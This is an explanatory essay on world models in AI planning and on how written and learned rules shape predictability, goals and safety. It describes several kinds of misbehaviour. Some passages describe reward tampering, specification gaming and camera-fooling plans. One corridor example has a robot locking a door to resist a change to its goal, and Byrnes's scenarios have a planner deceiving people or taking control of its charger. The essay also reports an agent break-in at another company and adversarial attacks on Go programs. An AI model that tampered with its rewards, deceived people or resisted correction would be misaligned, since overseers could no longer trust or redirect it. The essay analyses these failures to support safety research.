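Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, fixed dynamics and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. It also accepts goals, which can consist of up to n steps to complete in order or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate the probability p of any transition, with

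error ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the corridor has no staircase, the run continues after the robot reaches the dock, and moving right gets the robot off the wet square 4 with probability 0.8. The robot has to try this move 50 times. If it starts by moving left, it succeeds if at most k of the attempts work, and if it starts by moving right, it succeeds if more than k work. A competent robot picks the likelier bet, so it starts by moving right when k is small and switches to left at k = 40. Since 40 out of 50 is 0.8, its first moves at different values of k reveal the chance of getting off the wet square, even if it has no separate world model.

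This goal has 101 steps, consisting of the first move and 50 attempts, each followed by its result. For a perfect agent, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.06. With 10,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.006. For rare events, the error can be much larger relative to the probability. If an accident has a probability of 1 in 100, the limit at 101 steps is 0.014, which is more than the probability, so an agent could be excellent by this standard and still act as if the accident never happens.

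The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of that kind can have a policy that reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover the original MuZero either, because MuZero learns one game with one reward function and can't be given new goals. So an agent built for a narrow task without an explicit world model may not have an implicit one either.

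In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate probabilities on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes warns that the extension is less impressive than it sounds. The goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After the first move, an agent can pursue these goals optimally by wandering at random, because it isn't penalized for taking a long time. If it were, the result might no longer hold.

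Richens and colleagues see the theorem as good news for safety. People could extract a world model from an agent that was built without one and use it to check the agent's plans, and the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But even the small experiment involved 2,000 transition probabilities, and a robot with a camera has far too many possible states to list. The guarantee also depends on the agent's competence, so it is weakest for the goals at which the agent fails, where people most need a warning. If the agent acts competently given its own mistaken beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, which would be more useful for forecasting. Finally, the theorem establishes only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

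Leaving an explicit model out of a general agent with long-term goals therefore mostly hides the problem. The agent still depends on what it has learned about its environment, and mistakes in that knowledge can still cause it to act wrongly. But people no longer have a separate model they can query directly, or the plan that made MuZero so much easier to forecast in Sokoban.

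## How predictable systems with written rules are

Programs with written rules have often surprised their programmers, even when those programmers could read every line. Written rules make some things about a system predictable, but how much depends on the number of rules, how they interact and what else the system contains.

### Rules that outgrew their authors

In the late 1970s, Digital Equipment Corporation let customers assemble their own VAX computers from about 400 components. For each order, someone had to work out which parts were missing and where every board and cable should go. From 1980, a program called R1, later renamed XCON, did this with if-then rules. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) gives an example of a rule. If the program is assigning a power supply, the cabinet has room for one, and none is available, the program adds one of the right voltage and frequency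 to the order.

Each rule is fairly easy to read, but to predict what the program will do, a person also has to know which rule it will apply next. When several rules fitted the current state of the order, the program gave specialised rules priority over general ones. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built the program, wrote in *The Formative Years*, his 1981 account of its early history, that a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

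In spring 1979, McDermott guessed that the program's first 250 rules were about half of what it needed. By September it had 750, because special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at DEC expected it to soon get at least 90 per cent of orders right.

Factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders between May and December 1980. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and confusion by the person filing the report. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly one order in six. McDermott concluded that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

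One complaint was that the program added missing parts to incomplete orders, although this was one of the main reasons for building it. The factory assembled such orders without the missing parts while it asked the customer what to do, so it couldn't use the program's diagrams for about a fifth of its orders. McDermott knew what the rules did, but he didn't know how the factory handled these orders.

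XCON eventually became dependable. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But it became harder to change. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or more than eight a day.

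DEC's engineers couldn't take over the program just by reading its rules. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, that its maintenance group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, when the program had only about 1,000 rules. DEC later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Neumann reports that developers still found it increasingly difficult to make rules act in the right order, and had used various tricks over the years to force the order. Someone changing a rule could not be sure why an earlier developer had written it.

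XCON's design was partly to blame. Neumann points out that its rules mixed facts about computers with instructions about what to do next. A rule about power supplies might contain an extra condition whose only purpose was to delay it until another rule had run. DEC's new rule language, RIME, separated the two. It grouped rules by subtask and let developers specify the order of work for each group.

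The telephone company AT&T went further with PROSE, a program that stores facts about products instead of instructions (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*). On one shelf, for example, two types of circuit pack share seven slots, so the number of one type can be at most seven minus the number of the other. The software can detect contradictions between such facts, often before anyone uses them. To keep this checking manageable, its designers chose a language that can't express "not" and has no full version of "or". AT&T's products changed almost as quickly as DEC's, but Wright and colleagues found that the restricted language made upkeep easier and caused no major problems. Written rules are therefore much easier to check when they are written in a restricted language.

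Such checks can't find a rule that nobody thought of. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that programs specialised for one task often contain no statement of where their knowledge ends. A reader can see what such a program will do in the cases its rules cover, but may not notice that a case is missing.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Deep Blue had few such gaps, since it contained the complete rules of chess and an evaluation that people had written. Its programmers still couldn't predict its moves. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why in essays from 2008. Anyone who could always predict Garry Kasparov's next move could play as well as Kasparov by making the predicted moves, so a much weaker player must fail to predict many of them. But a weak player who knows that Kasparov is trying to win, and how good he is, can still predict that he will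 beat a beginner.

The argument leaves room for some predictions, such as a forced recapture. It depends only on the player's skill, not on where the player's knowledge of the rules came from, so it applies equally to Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero. If people can't guess MuZero's moves in Go, that alone doesn't show that its learned model made it less predictable, because they can't guess AlphaZero's moves either.

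Predicting the outcome is harder than the chess example suggests, because it requires knowing the system's goal. In an essay on AI safety, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject, as a general argument for safety, the claim that nobody needs to foresee the next move of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as long as it brings the program closer to winning. If a system's goal is just a summary of its behaviour, people have to predict the behaviour before they can know the goal. If the system acquired its goal in training, the goal may differ from the one its designers intended. They accept that a goal built in by hand would solve the problem, but doubt that the most capable future systems will have one.

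Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no simple method could predict whether a highly intelligent system will act safely. If one existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance, which they consider impossible. But their argument doesn't rule out guarantees that hold whatever the system decides. If a chess program must choose from a written list of legal moves, anyone can be certain that its next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be. The program could predict this about itself too, because the prediction doesn't depend on its deliberation.

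### Beating a superhuman Go program

The outcome is also predictable only if the system stays competent in the situations it meets. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo has the written rules of Go, a learned evaluation and a learned policy prior. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely.

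The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo. In its tree search, the attacker predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network, so it needed the network's outputs but not its internal numbers. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

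The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early. The attacker then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead on points. KataGo had trained with the scoring rules that made this possible. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo's network playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a handwritten rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same attacker.

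The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play far better than any human. The attacker still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million simulations per move and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

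Amateurs could beat the attacker, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so no single scale of skill predicts all three results. Anyone who predicted that KataGo would beat the attacker because of its superhuman strength would nearly always have been wrong. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

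KataGo's written rules were correct, and its search contained only positions that could really arise. The mistake was in what the network had learned about rings. For most of the game, the network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. The estimate then collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move before. More search helped because following moves under exact rules eventually leads to the capture, but the network's poor estimates directed little of the search towards it.

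AlphaZero's design is vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues report that another team attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 simulations per move. Neither team attacked MuZero, but it also learns Go by playing itself, so it could easily have similar blind spots. Extra search might protect MuZero less than it protects KataGo, because MuZero would predict the capture with its learned model, whereas KataGo computes it from the rules.

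### Three attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded to the attack by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training new attackers against each.

For their own first repair, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For their other repair, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

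| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
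| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences either helped or taught the researchers something about the cause. After nine rounds, the defended program beat every earlier attacker in the series, and the separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the program used 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. But the network had to learn a new defence for rings with a different size or interior, while a person who understands one ring attack can easily defend against the others. Because the vision transformer failed, convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause. The researchers suspect self-play training, in which a program never meets an opponent that plays differently from itself.

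The gift attack shows that giving a network a written rule can help very little. KataGo needlessly gave the attacker two stones in a position where its natural reply was to capture one stone back. That recapture was illegal because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained under the rule and its network received a marker for each move the rule forbade.

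The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later networks. The attacks still show that a program with exact written rules can lose in ways that neither its designers nor professional players had foreseen.

### Faults in handwritten physics

Unlike the rules of Go, handwritten simulators of the physical world are approximations, and a system that optimises its score in one can find where the approximation fails.

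Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected many such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, the engineer Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design controllers for braking aircraft as they landed. Some got near-perfect scores by applying an enormous force. The force was too large for the simulator, which recorded it as a very small one, so a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft appeared gentle.

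*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar result at OpenAI, where simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. Seekers used the ramps to climb over walls. Some hiders learned to exploit how the simulator handled contact between objects, and pushed the ramps through the outer walls so that the seekers couldn't use them.

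These systems didn't search a world model before each action, but they selected behaviour by its simulated score, as planners do when they exploit errors in a learned model. The main difference is what people can do once they notice the problem. A programmer can look up how a hand-written simulator stores a force and correct it. With a learned simulator, somebody would have to find out what the network had got wrong and then retrain it, without knowing in advance what else the training would change. Neither kind of simulator warns people that it contains such a fault.

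### Written and learned planners on the road

Driving offers a more direct comparison of written and learned planners. The nuPlan benchmark tests a planner in scenes from real city traffic and scores its driving from 0 to 100 on measures such as collisions, progress and comfort. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presented a simple planner with handwritten rules. It generates 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. It then simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming other vehicles keep their present speed and direction, and picks the one that scores best under handwritten scoring rules.

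This rule-based planner scored 93 when the other traffic replayed its recorded movements and 92 when the traffic reacted to the planner. On a separate test of predicting where the human driver had gone, a learned planner from the same researchers scored 86 and the rule-based planner scored 42. But when the learned planner had to drive, it scored 50 with replayed traffic and 54 with reacting traffic. An extended version of the rule-based planner, with a learned part that adjusted only the later portion of its path, won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

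Learned planners have since improved. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, compared theirs with the written planner on a selection of difficult scenes:

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Written planner | 65 | 75 |
| Learned planner | 76 | 69 |

Difficult scenes lowered the written planner's score considerably, and which planner did better depended on how the other traffic behaved.

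These scores measure how well a planner drives, not how well people can predict what it will do. The planner with written rules is easier to predict. Its candidate plans all stay within a metre of the centre of its lane, so anyone who reads the list can tell that it will stop behind a lorry parked across the lane and stay there. A learned planner may find a way around the lorry, but people have to test it to find out.

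Most of the learned planners in these comparisons produce a path directly instead of searching over a learned world model. Qu and colleagues used two driving simulators to test a planner that does search over one. In CARLA, it completed 95 per cent of its routes on average. In MetaDrive, its reward per drive fell from 53.4 in ordinary traffic to 49.0 in traffic designed to cause dangerous situations. These simulator results aren't comparable with nuPlan scores. Qu and colleagues still regard rare, dangerous situations as the main obstacle to using learned driving systems on the road. A planner with written rules doesn't have to learn from crashes, but the people who write its rules have to anticipate those situations.

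### What written rules secure

If a planner's world model contains the exact rules of a game, no illegal move can enter its search. This matters more than it may seem, because a program that learned chess from records of games can be led into illegal moves on purpose. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an opponent for programs that learn to continue a written list of moves. Before each turn, the opponent gives every legal move m available to it the score

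score(m) = highest probability that the program gives to any illegal reply after m

and plays the move with the highest score. Another version of the opponent picks the move after which the program's internal picture of the board, as read by a probe, is most wrong. Against a program that must choose from a written list of legal moves, the illegal-move attack has nothing to work with, since every illegal reply has a probability of zero. But the rule excludes only illegal moves. KataGo's disastrous moves were all legal.

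People can also check a written rule without running the whole system. If they confirm that the rule for moving a bishop is correct, it will be correct in every search that uses it. Testing a learned model on a thousand bishop moves gives evidence about other bishop moves, but doesn't guarantee that the model will get them right. Checking individual rules helps less when the result depends on the order in which thousands of rules act, as XCON's maintainers found.

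Finally, written rules make it easier to find and correct a fault. An engineer checked each XCON problem report to determine whether the order was really wrong and whether the component list, a rule or the input was the cause. The engineer then sent the report to the people responsible for that part. This process required trained staff, and a new rule could interfere with old ones, but the staff could change the faulty rule itself.

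KataGo's passing weakness was easier to fix than its ring weakness. One handwritten rule was enough to stop the attacker that used the passing trick in every test game. Wang and colleagues traced part of the ring weakness to a few groups of numbers in the network's 26th layer, which changed sharply when they altered a single stone to break a ring, but this didn't give them a rule they could correct. KataGo's developer had to retrain the network, and new attackers then beat it with differently shaped rings.

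## Where the goal sits and how people can specify it

People can often predict that a strong player will win without predicting its moves, but only if they know what counts as winning for that player. Anyone who read Deep Blue's code could learn this, because its programmers had written down both checkmate and the features of a good position. MuZero's designers also write down a goal, as a reward function, but the trained program never uses it. Its search relies on predictions that the networks learned from the reward, and these can differ from what the designers wrote.

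### From the reward function to the search

The reward function is part of the game or the training system around it. It directly shapes MuZero's reward and value predictions, but it affects the policy prior only through past searches, which used those predictions to compare actions.

If an engineer deleted the reward function after training, MuZero would play exactly as before. In chess, Go and shogi, MuZero doesn't predict rewards for individual moves, so its value network must represent the whole goal.

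An unwanted action can therefore have several causes. The designers may have chosen the wrong reward, as they seem to have done when MuZero gave too few bits to the slides in YouTube slideshows. The reward may be right, but the networks may predict it badly in an unfamiliar situation. Or the prior may give a good action such a low probability that the search never tries it. Reading the reward function can reveal a badly chosen reward, but not a bad prediction or a bad prior.

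### Replacing the goal after training

Suppose the owner of the corridor replaces the staircase on square 1 with a new charging dock and removes the old dock, leaving a hole in square 5. Reaching square 1 now gives a reward of +10, and reaching square 5 gives a reward of −10. An engineer retrains the part of the robot's network that predicts rewards and leaves the rest unchanged.

If the robot looks one move ahead from square 3, it adds the reward for that move to the old value of the next square. Moving right scores −1 + 10 = 9 and moving left scores −1 + 8 = 7, so the robot heads towards the hole. If it looks two moves ahead, moving right twice scores −11 and moving left twice scores 9, so it goes left. A deep enough search can correct for an outdated value network, but in Go or a large building the search usually stops long before it reaches the new reward. An outdated prior makes this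 worse, since the search may never try a move that used to be bad.

Retraining the value network and the prior inside the learned model might not be enough either, because He and colleagues found that the model can be very inaccurate when evaluating policies unlike the agent's own. A robot that has always gone right has little experience of going left, so if the new goal requires going left, its model is least accurate about the moves it has to plan.

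The model may also lack information the new goal needs, since a value-equivalent model has to retain only what mattered for the old reward. If the owner adds a penalty for breaking the vase, the latent state may not show whether the vase is whole. The engineer would then have to retrain the representation function on camera images, with the new penalty included. How much the original MuZero discards is uncertain, because Guei and colleagues' decoder changed what the latent states contained.

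AlphaZero's goal isn't easy to replace either. To make it try to lose at chess, its designers could reverse the sign of the final result, but they would then have to retrain the value network and the prior. The written rules, such as the code for moving a bishop, would stay correct.

| Design | Where the goal is | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Written result and evaluation | Rewriting the code |
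| AlphaZero | Written result, learned value and prior | A change to the written result, then retraining |
| MuZero | Learned reward, value and prior, plus what the latent state retains | New experience and retraining of all three networks |
| Dreamer 4 | Learned reward model and policy | A new reward model, then training the policy inside the world model |
| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 | An image supplied at run time | Another image |

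### Goals supplied at run time

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 can take a new goal without retraining because their models learn what result an action will have, not how good that result is. People supply the goal as an image.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that people can use a world model by specifying a target state and letting an optimisation procedure find the actions that lead to it.

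V-JEPA 2's developers tested the idea on real robot arms. According to their abstract, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints, they first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then taught it the effects of actions with less than 62 hours of robot video. The arms, in two laboratories, picked up and placed objects to match goal images. The developers collected no data from the robots in those laboratories and gave the system no reward or training for these tasks.

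So a planner with a learned model can be much easier to redirect than MuZero. But a goal image is a crude instruction. A picture of a cup on a shelf also shows the lighting and everything else on the shelf, and the encoder determines how much a difference in each detail counts. The picture doesn't show the route, so it can't specify that the robot should avoid knocking over a glass on the way. The planner also relies on a predicted result to compare with the goal, and that prediction may be wrong. In the failed plans that Tian and colleagues studied, the predicted distance to the goal often looked fine.

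### LeCun's case for stated costs

LeCun argues that people could control a planner by writing down costs for it to minimise. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a design in which one module suggests a sequence of actions and a learned world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, and the system adjusts the actions to reduce the total. It carries out the first action, or the first few, and then plans again. The cost of a state s is

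C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

IC is the "intrinsic cost", a fixed function with separate terms for conditions such as overheating and a low battery. TC is a learned critic that predicts future intrinsic costs, much as MuZero's value network predicts future rewards. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u to suit the task. Unlike MuZero, this system would apply its designers' own cost function to the futures it predicts.

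LeCun considers stating an objective much simpler than writing a response for every condition, as the programmers of a rule-based system do. He also considers it more robust, because the system can find another way to meet the objective when circumstances change. Some cost terms would serve as safety guardrails. To prevent drift towards bad behaviour, he requires that neither learning nor outside modification can alter the intrinsic cost.

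LeCun has since made this a selling point. In a February 2025 talk quoted by Language Log, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than by fine-tuning, the extra training that companies use to shape how language models behave. AMI Labs, the company he co-founded to develop world models, promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he warned in April 2026 that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". A Chinese news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), quotes him as saying in Seoul that October that future objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting. He conceded that building this wouldn't be simple, but called it an engineering problem.

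The design has an advantage over fine-tuning because people can write a cost in one place and the planner will apply it to every plan it considers. But the 2022 version adds the guardrail costs to the other costs, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them, just as the parcel outweighed the penalty for taking the stairs. LeCun warns that letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the guardrails hard to control.

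The guardrails also don't apply all the time. Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes that the system learn a fast policy by imitating its own plans. When it acts on this policy, it chooses actions without using the world model or the cost module. The costs then affect its behaviour only through what the policy learned earlier, as in the version of MuZero that compressed video without a search.

Making the cost function unchangeable also causes trouble if the designers got it wrong, because a ban on outside modification, taken literally, would stop them from correcting it.

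### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that this design might lead to controllable AI. But he argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would achieve this, at least for a system that can do human-level scientific research.

Some of the costs LeCun suggests, such as equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, would make a system harder to control. If a low battery adds to the cost and a capable planner predicts that people might not recharge it, then plans that secure its own power supply will score well. These could include deceiving people or taking control of the charger. Byrnes thinks removing the three costs wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and a useful goal such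 as designing a better solar cell also favours plans that keep the system running and give it more resources.

LeCun also suggests costs that would encourage good behaviour towards people, such as making human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. His paper doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

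- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising the robot?
- Is a human in pain?

A network learns to predict these ratings, with pain counting negatively. The designers then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin until, delirious, they praise it. The robot could get the best possible score on all five questions this way. Byrnes doesn't think it would necessarily do this, but he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't do something similar.

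The robot could meet situations unlike any that people had rated, and the frozen network might score them wrongly. The critic could also misjudge the future costs of unfamiliar plans. A planner makes both errors worse by searching for low-cost plans, and the experiments on model exploitation support this claim.

### Answers to Byrnes

If people write the cost function correctly, random errors in the learned model seem likely to make a planner clumsy rather than dangerous, because they cause failures without giving it a new goal. But if the model consistently overrates one kind of plan, the planner will keep choosing plans of that kind, and an observer could easily mistake this for a different goal. Byrnes also says that nobody can write a correct cost function.

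*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a collection of replies to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture and claims only that they might address the problems. It adds that studying the design is good practice for finding flaws in safety proposals, even if nobody ever builds it.

LeCun's public comments mostly concern engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their limits, including a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This is a good argument for better containment, but it also supports Byrnes's case. If agents can do what people asked and still break into another company's systems, then people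 left something out of the request. With a planner that has stated costs, somebody would also have had to think of the break-in and add a cost for it.

The disagreement is narrower for the products AMI Labs has announced, which include industrial process control. An engineer can write a cost function for a tank's temperature and pressure, and sensors can measure both. Byrnes's objection matters most for a system that has broad goals and can find plans its designers never considered. LeCun hopes to build such systems eventually, but he hasn't shown what their cost functions should be.

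### Goals in a model without labels

A written cost can only use what the model provides. In a handwritten model of the corridor, the programmer names the robot's position, so "square 1" in the cost means square 1 in the model. A learned latent state has no such names. Someone might discover that one of MuZero's 256 grids tracks the vase and write a cost that reads this grid. But further training can change what the grid represents, and the unchanged cost will then measure something else. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost has the same problem if it reads a learned state.

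Peter de Blanc described a general form of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean a system's model of its environment, including the states and objects it distinguishes. If people define a goal in terms of one ontology and the system replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

De Blanc proposed matching the states of the new model with those of the old one so that actions have effects as similar as possible in both. Each new state then gets a weighted average of the scores of the old states it matches. Suppose the corridor robot's new model includes positions between squares. A position halfway onto the dock might match squares 4 and 5 equally. If arriving on those squares scores −1 and +10, the halfway position scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. Yet a robot halfway onto the dock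 may not charge at all. The original goal never specified whether "halfway" counts, so no matching method can recover the designers' answer from it.

A handwritten model can have this problem too when people revise it, but they can see which names have changed and decide what the goal should mean now. A learned model's concepts can change during training without anyone noticing.

### The diamond in the vault

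*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the model contains the right information but people can't use it. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and its planner searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

A good plan, in which the diamond stays in the vault, can produce the same video as a bad plan, in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A score based on the video would then rate both plans equally. The model may well represent the theft internally, since predicting the video correctly requires computing how the picture got in front of the camera.

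In a handwritten simulator, the programmer could avoid the problem by scoring the variable for the diamond's position and ignoring the camera, though this would work only if the simulator covered the thief's tricks. A learned model doesn't come with a labeled variable for the diamond's position, so people have to find or train something that translates the model's internal numbers into an answer to "Is the diamond still there?"

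The obvious method is to train a second network, called a reporter, on cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters could answer all of these cases correctly. One translates what the model represents about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

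Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translating reporter, such as penalising reporters that are too complex or too slow. They could imagine a case where each would fail. For example, the model's concepts might be so unlike human ones that predicting a person's belief is simpler than translating. These are worst cases, and real models may be easier to translate. The probes that recovered plans from Sokoban networks show that simple translation sometimes works, though the researchers could check every answer against the game.

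The problem could be worse with MuZero than with the vault's model. If people rewarded MuZero for good-looking video, a stolen diamond would not change the reward as long as the picture stayed in place. Training would then do little to make MuZero's model represent the theft, and a reporter might have nothing to translate.

### Tampering with the reward

The vault plan fools the camera without changing the scoring method, but a system might also change the score itself. Lehman and colleagues describe a case of simulated evolution in which people scored programs by comparing their output with a file of correct answers. Some evolved programs deleted the file, which gave them a perfect score. MuZero can't do this in Go, because no move affects the code that scores the game, but a robot might be able to reach the computer that calculates its reward.

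Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed that the system judge every imagined future by its present reward function, even if the reward function would change along the way. Write R for the reward function and θ for its settings, which the system's actions may alter. An ordinary planner maximises the rewards it expects to receive:

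Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

The proposed planner uses the present settings throughout:

Σ R(sₜ; θ_now)

Suppose a laptop on square 2 calculates the corridor robot's reward, and bumping into it changes the reward for reaching the dock on square 5 from 10 to 1,000. From square 3, going straight to the dock earns −1 + 10 = 9. Going left to the laptop and then right three times earns −3 + 1,000 = 997, so an ordinary planner that can predict the change will choose the detour. The proposed planner scores both routes with the present reward function, which gives the detour only −3 + 10 = 7, so it goes straight to the dock.

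This remedy needs an explicit model that predicts future states in a form the reward function can take as input. A network with no separate model can't apply it before acting, because it doesn't predict futures that could be evaluated. MuZero has an explicit model, but it predicts the reward itself. If the robot ever bumped the laptop during training, the dynamics network would learn to predict a reward of 1,000, and the detour would score higher in later searches. Engineers could freeze the reward prediction beforehand, but they would then rely on a learned score in situations its training hadn't covered, as in Byrnes's example. A model that predicts observations suits the proposal better, provided people can write a reward function for its predictions.

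The remedy stops the planner from gaining by changing the reward function, but the planner can still gain by feeding it false information. If the reward function checks for the dock in a camera image, the planner can earn +10 under the present settings by putting a picture of the dock in front of the lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the system's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. That would help if people could identify the relevant belief in the model, but they would face the same difficulty as with the diamond.

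A planner that evaluates everything with its present reward function may also resist legitimate changes. Suppose that after the robot's next move an engineer will change the reward so that the robot goes to square 1, which still has its staircase under the present settings. If the robot moves right and then follows the new reward back to square 1, the trip scores −1 − 1 − 1 − 10 = −13 under the present reward function. If the robot could instead lock the door, for a reward of −1, and then go to the dock, it would get 8 in total. A planner that takes its own future change of course into account will therefore lock the door.

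Everitt and colleagues describe a second version of the robot that plans as if it will always follow its present reward function. Going straight to the dock scores 9 and locking the door first scores 8, so the robot leaves the door open. The engineer can then change its goal, though the robot will have wasted a move going right.

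## Safety checks that rely on a learned model

Designers who can't write down everything a planner should take into account can try to stop it from doing particular harmful things. A learned world model seems well suited to this because it predicts the result of an action before the system takes it, but a check that uses the model is only as reliable as those predictions. If the corridor robot's model predicts a fall down the stairs, a check can reject the plan while the robot is still on square 3.

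### Shields built on written rules

A shield, which filters out forbidden actions, needs an explicit specification of what is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning in 2018, and Wang and colleagues include them in *Towards Safe World Models*, their October 2026 survey of 163 works.

A shield that looks only one move ahead can allow a move that makes a fall unavoidable. Suppose the robot is rolling left towards the staircase on square 1. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 squares per move, and it can change its speed by at most 1 before each move. If it is on square 4 at speed 2 and keeps its speed, it reaches square 2. A one-move check would allow the move because the robot hasn't fallen yet. But on the next move, even braking only slows it to speed 1, which carries it onto the staircase.

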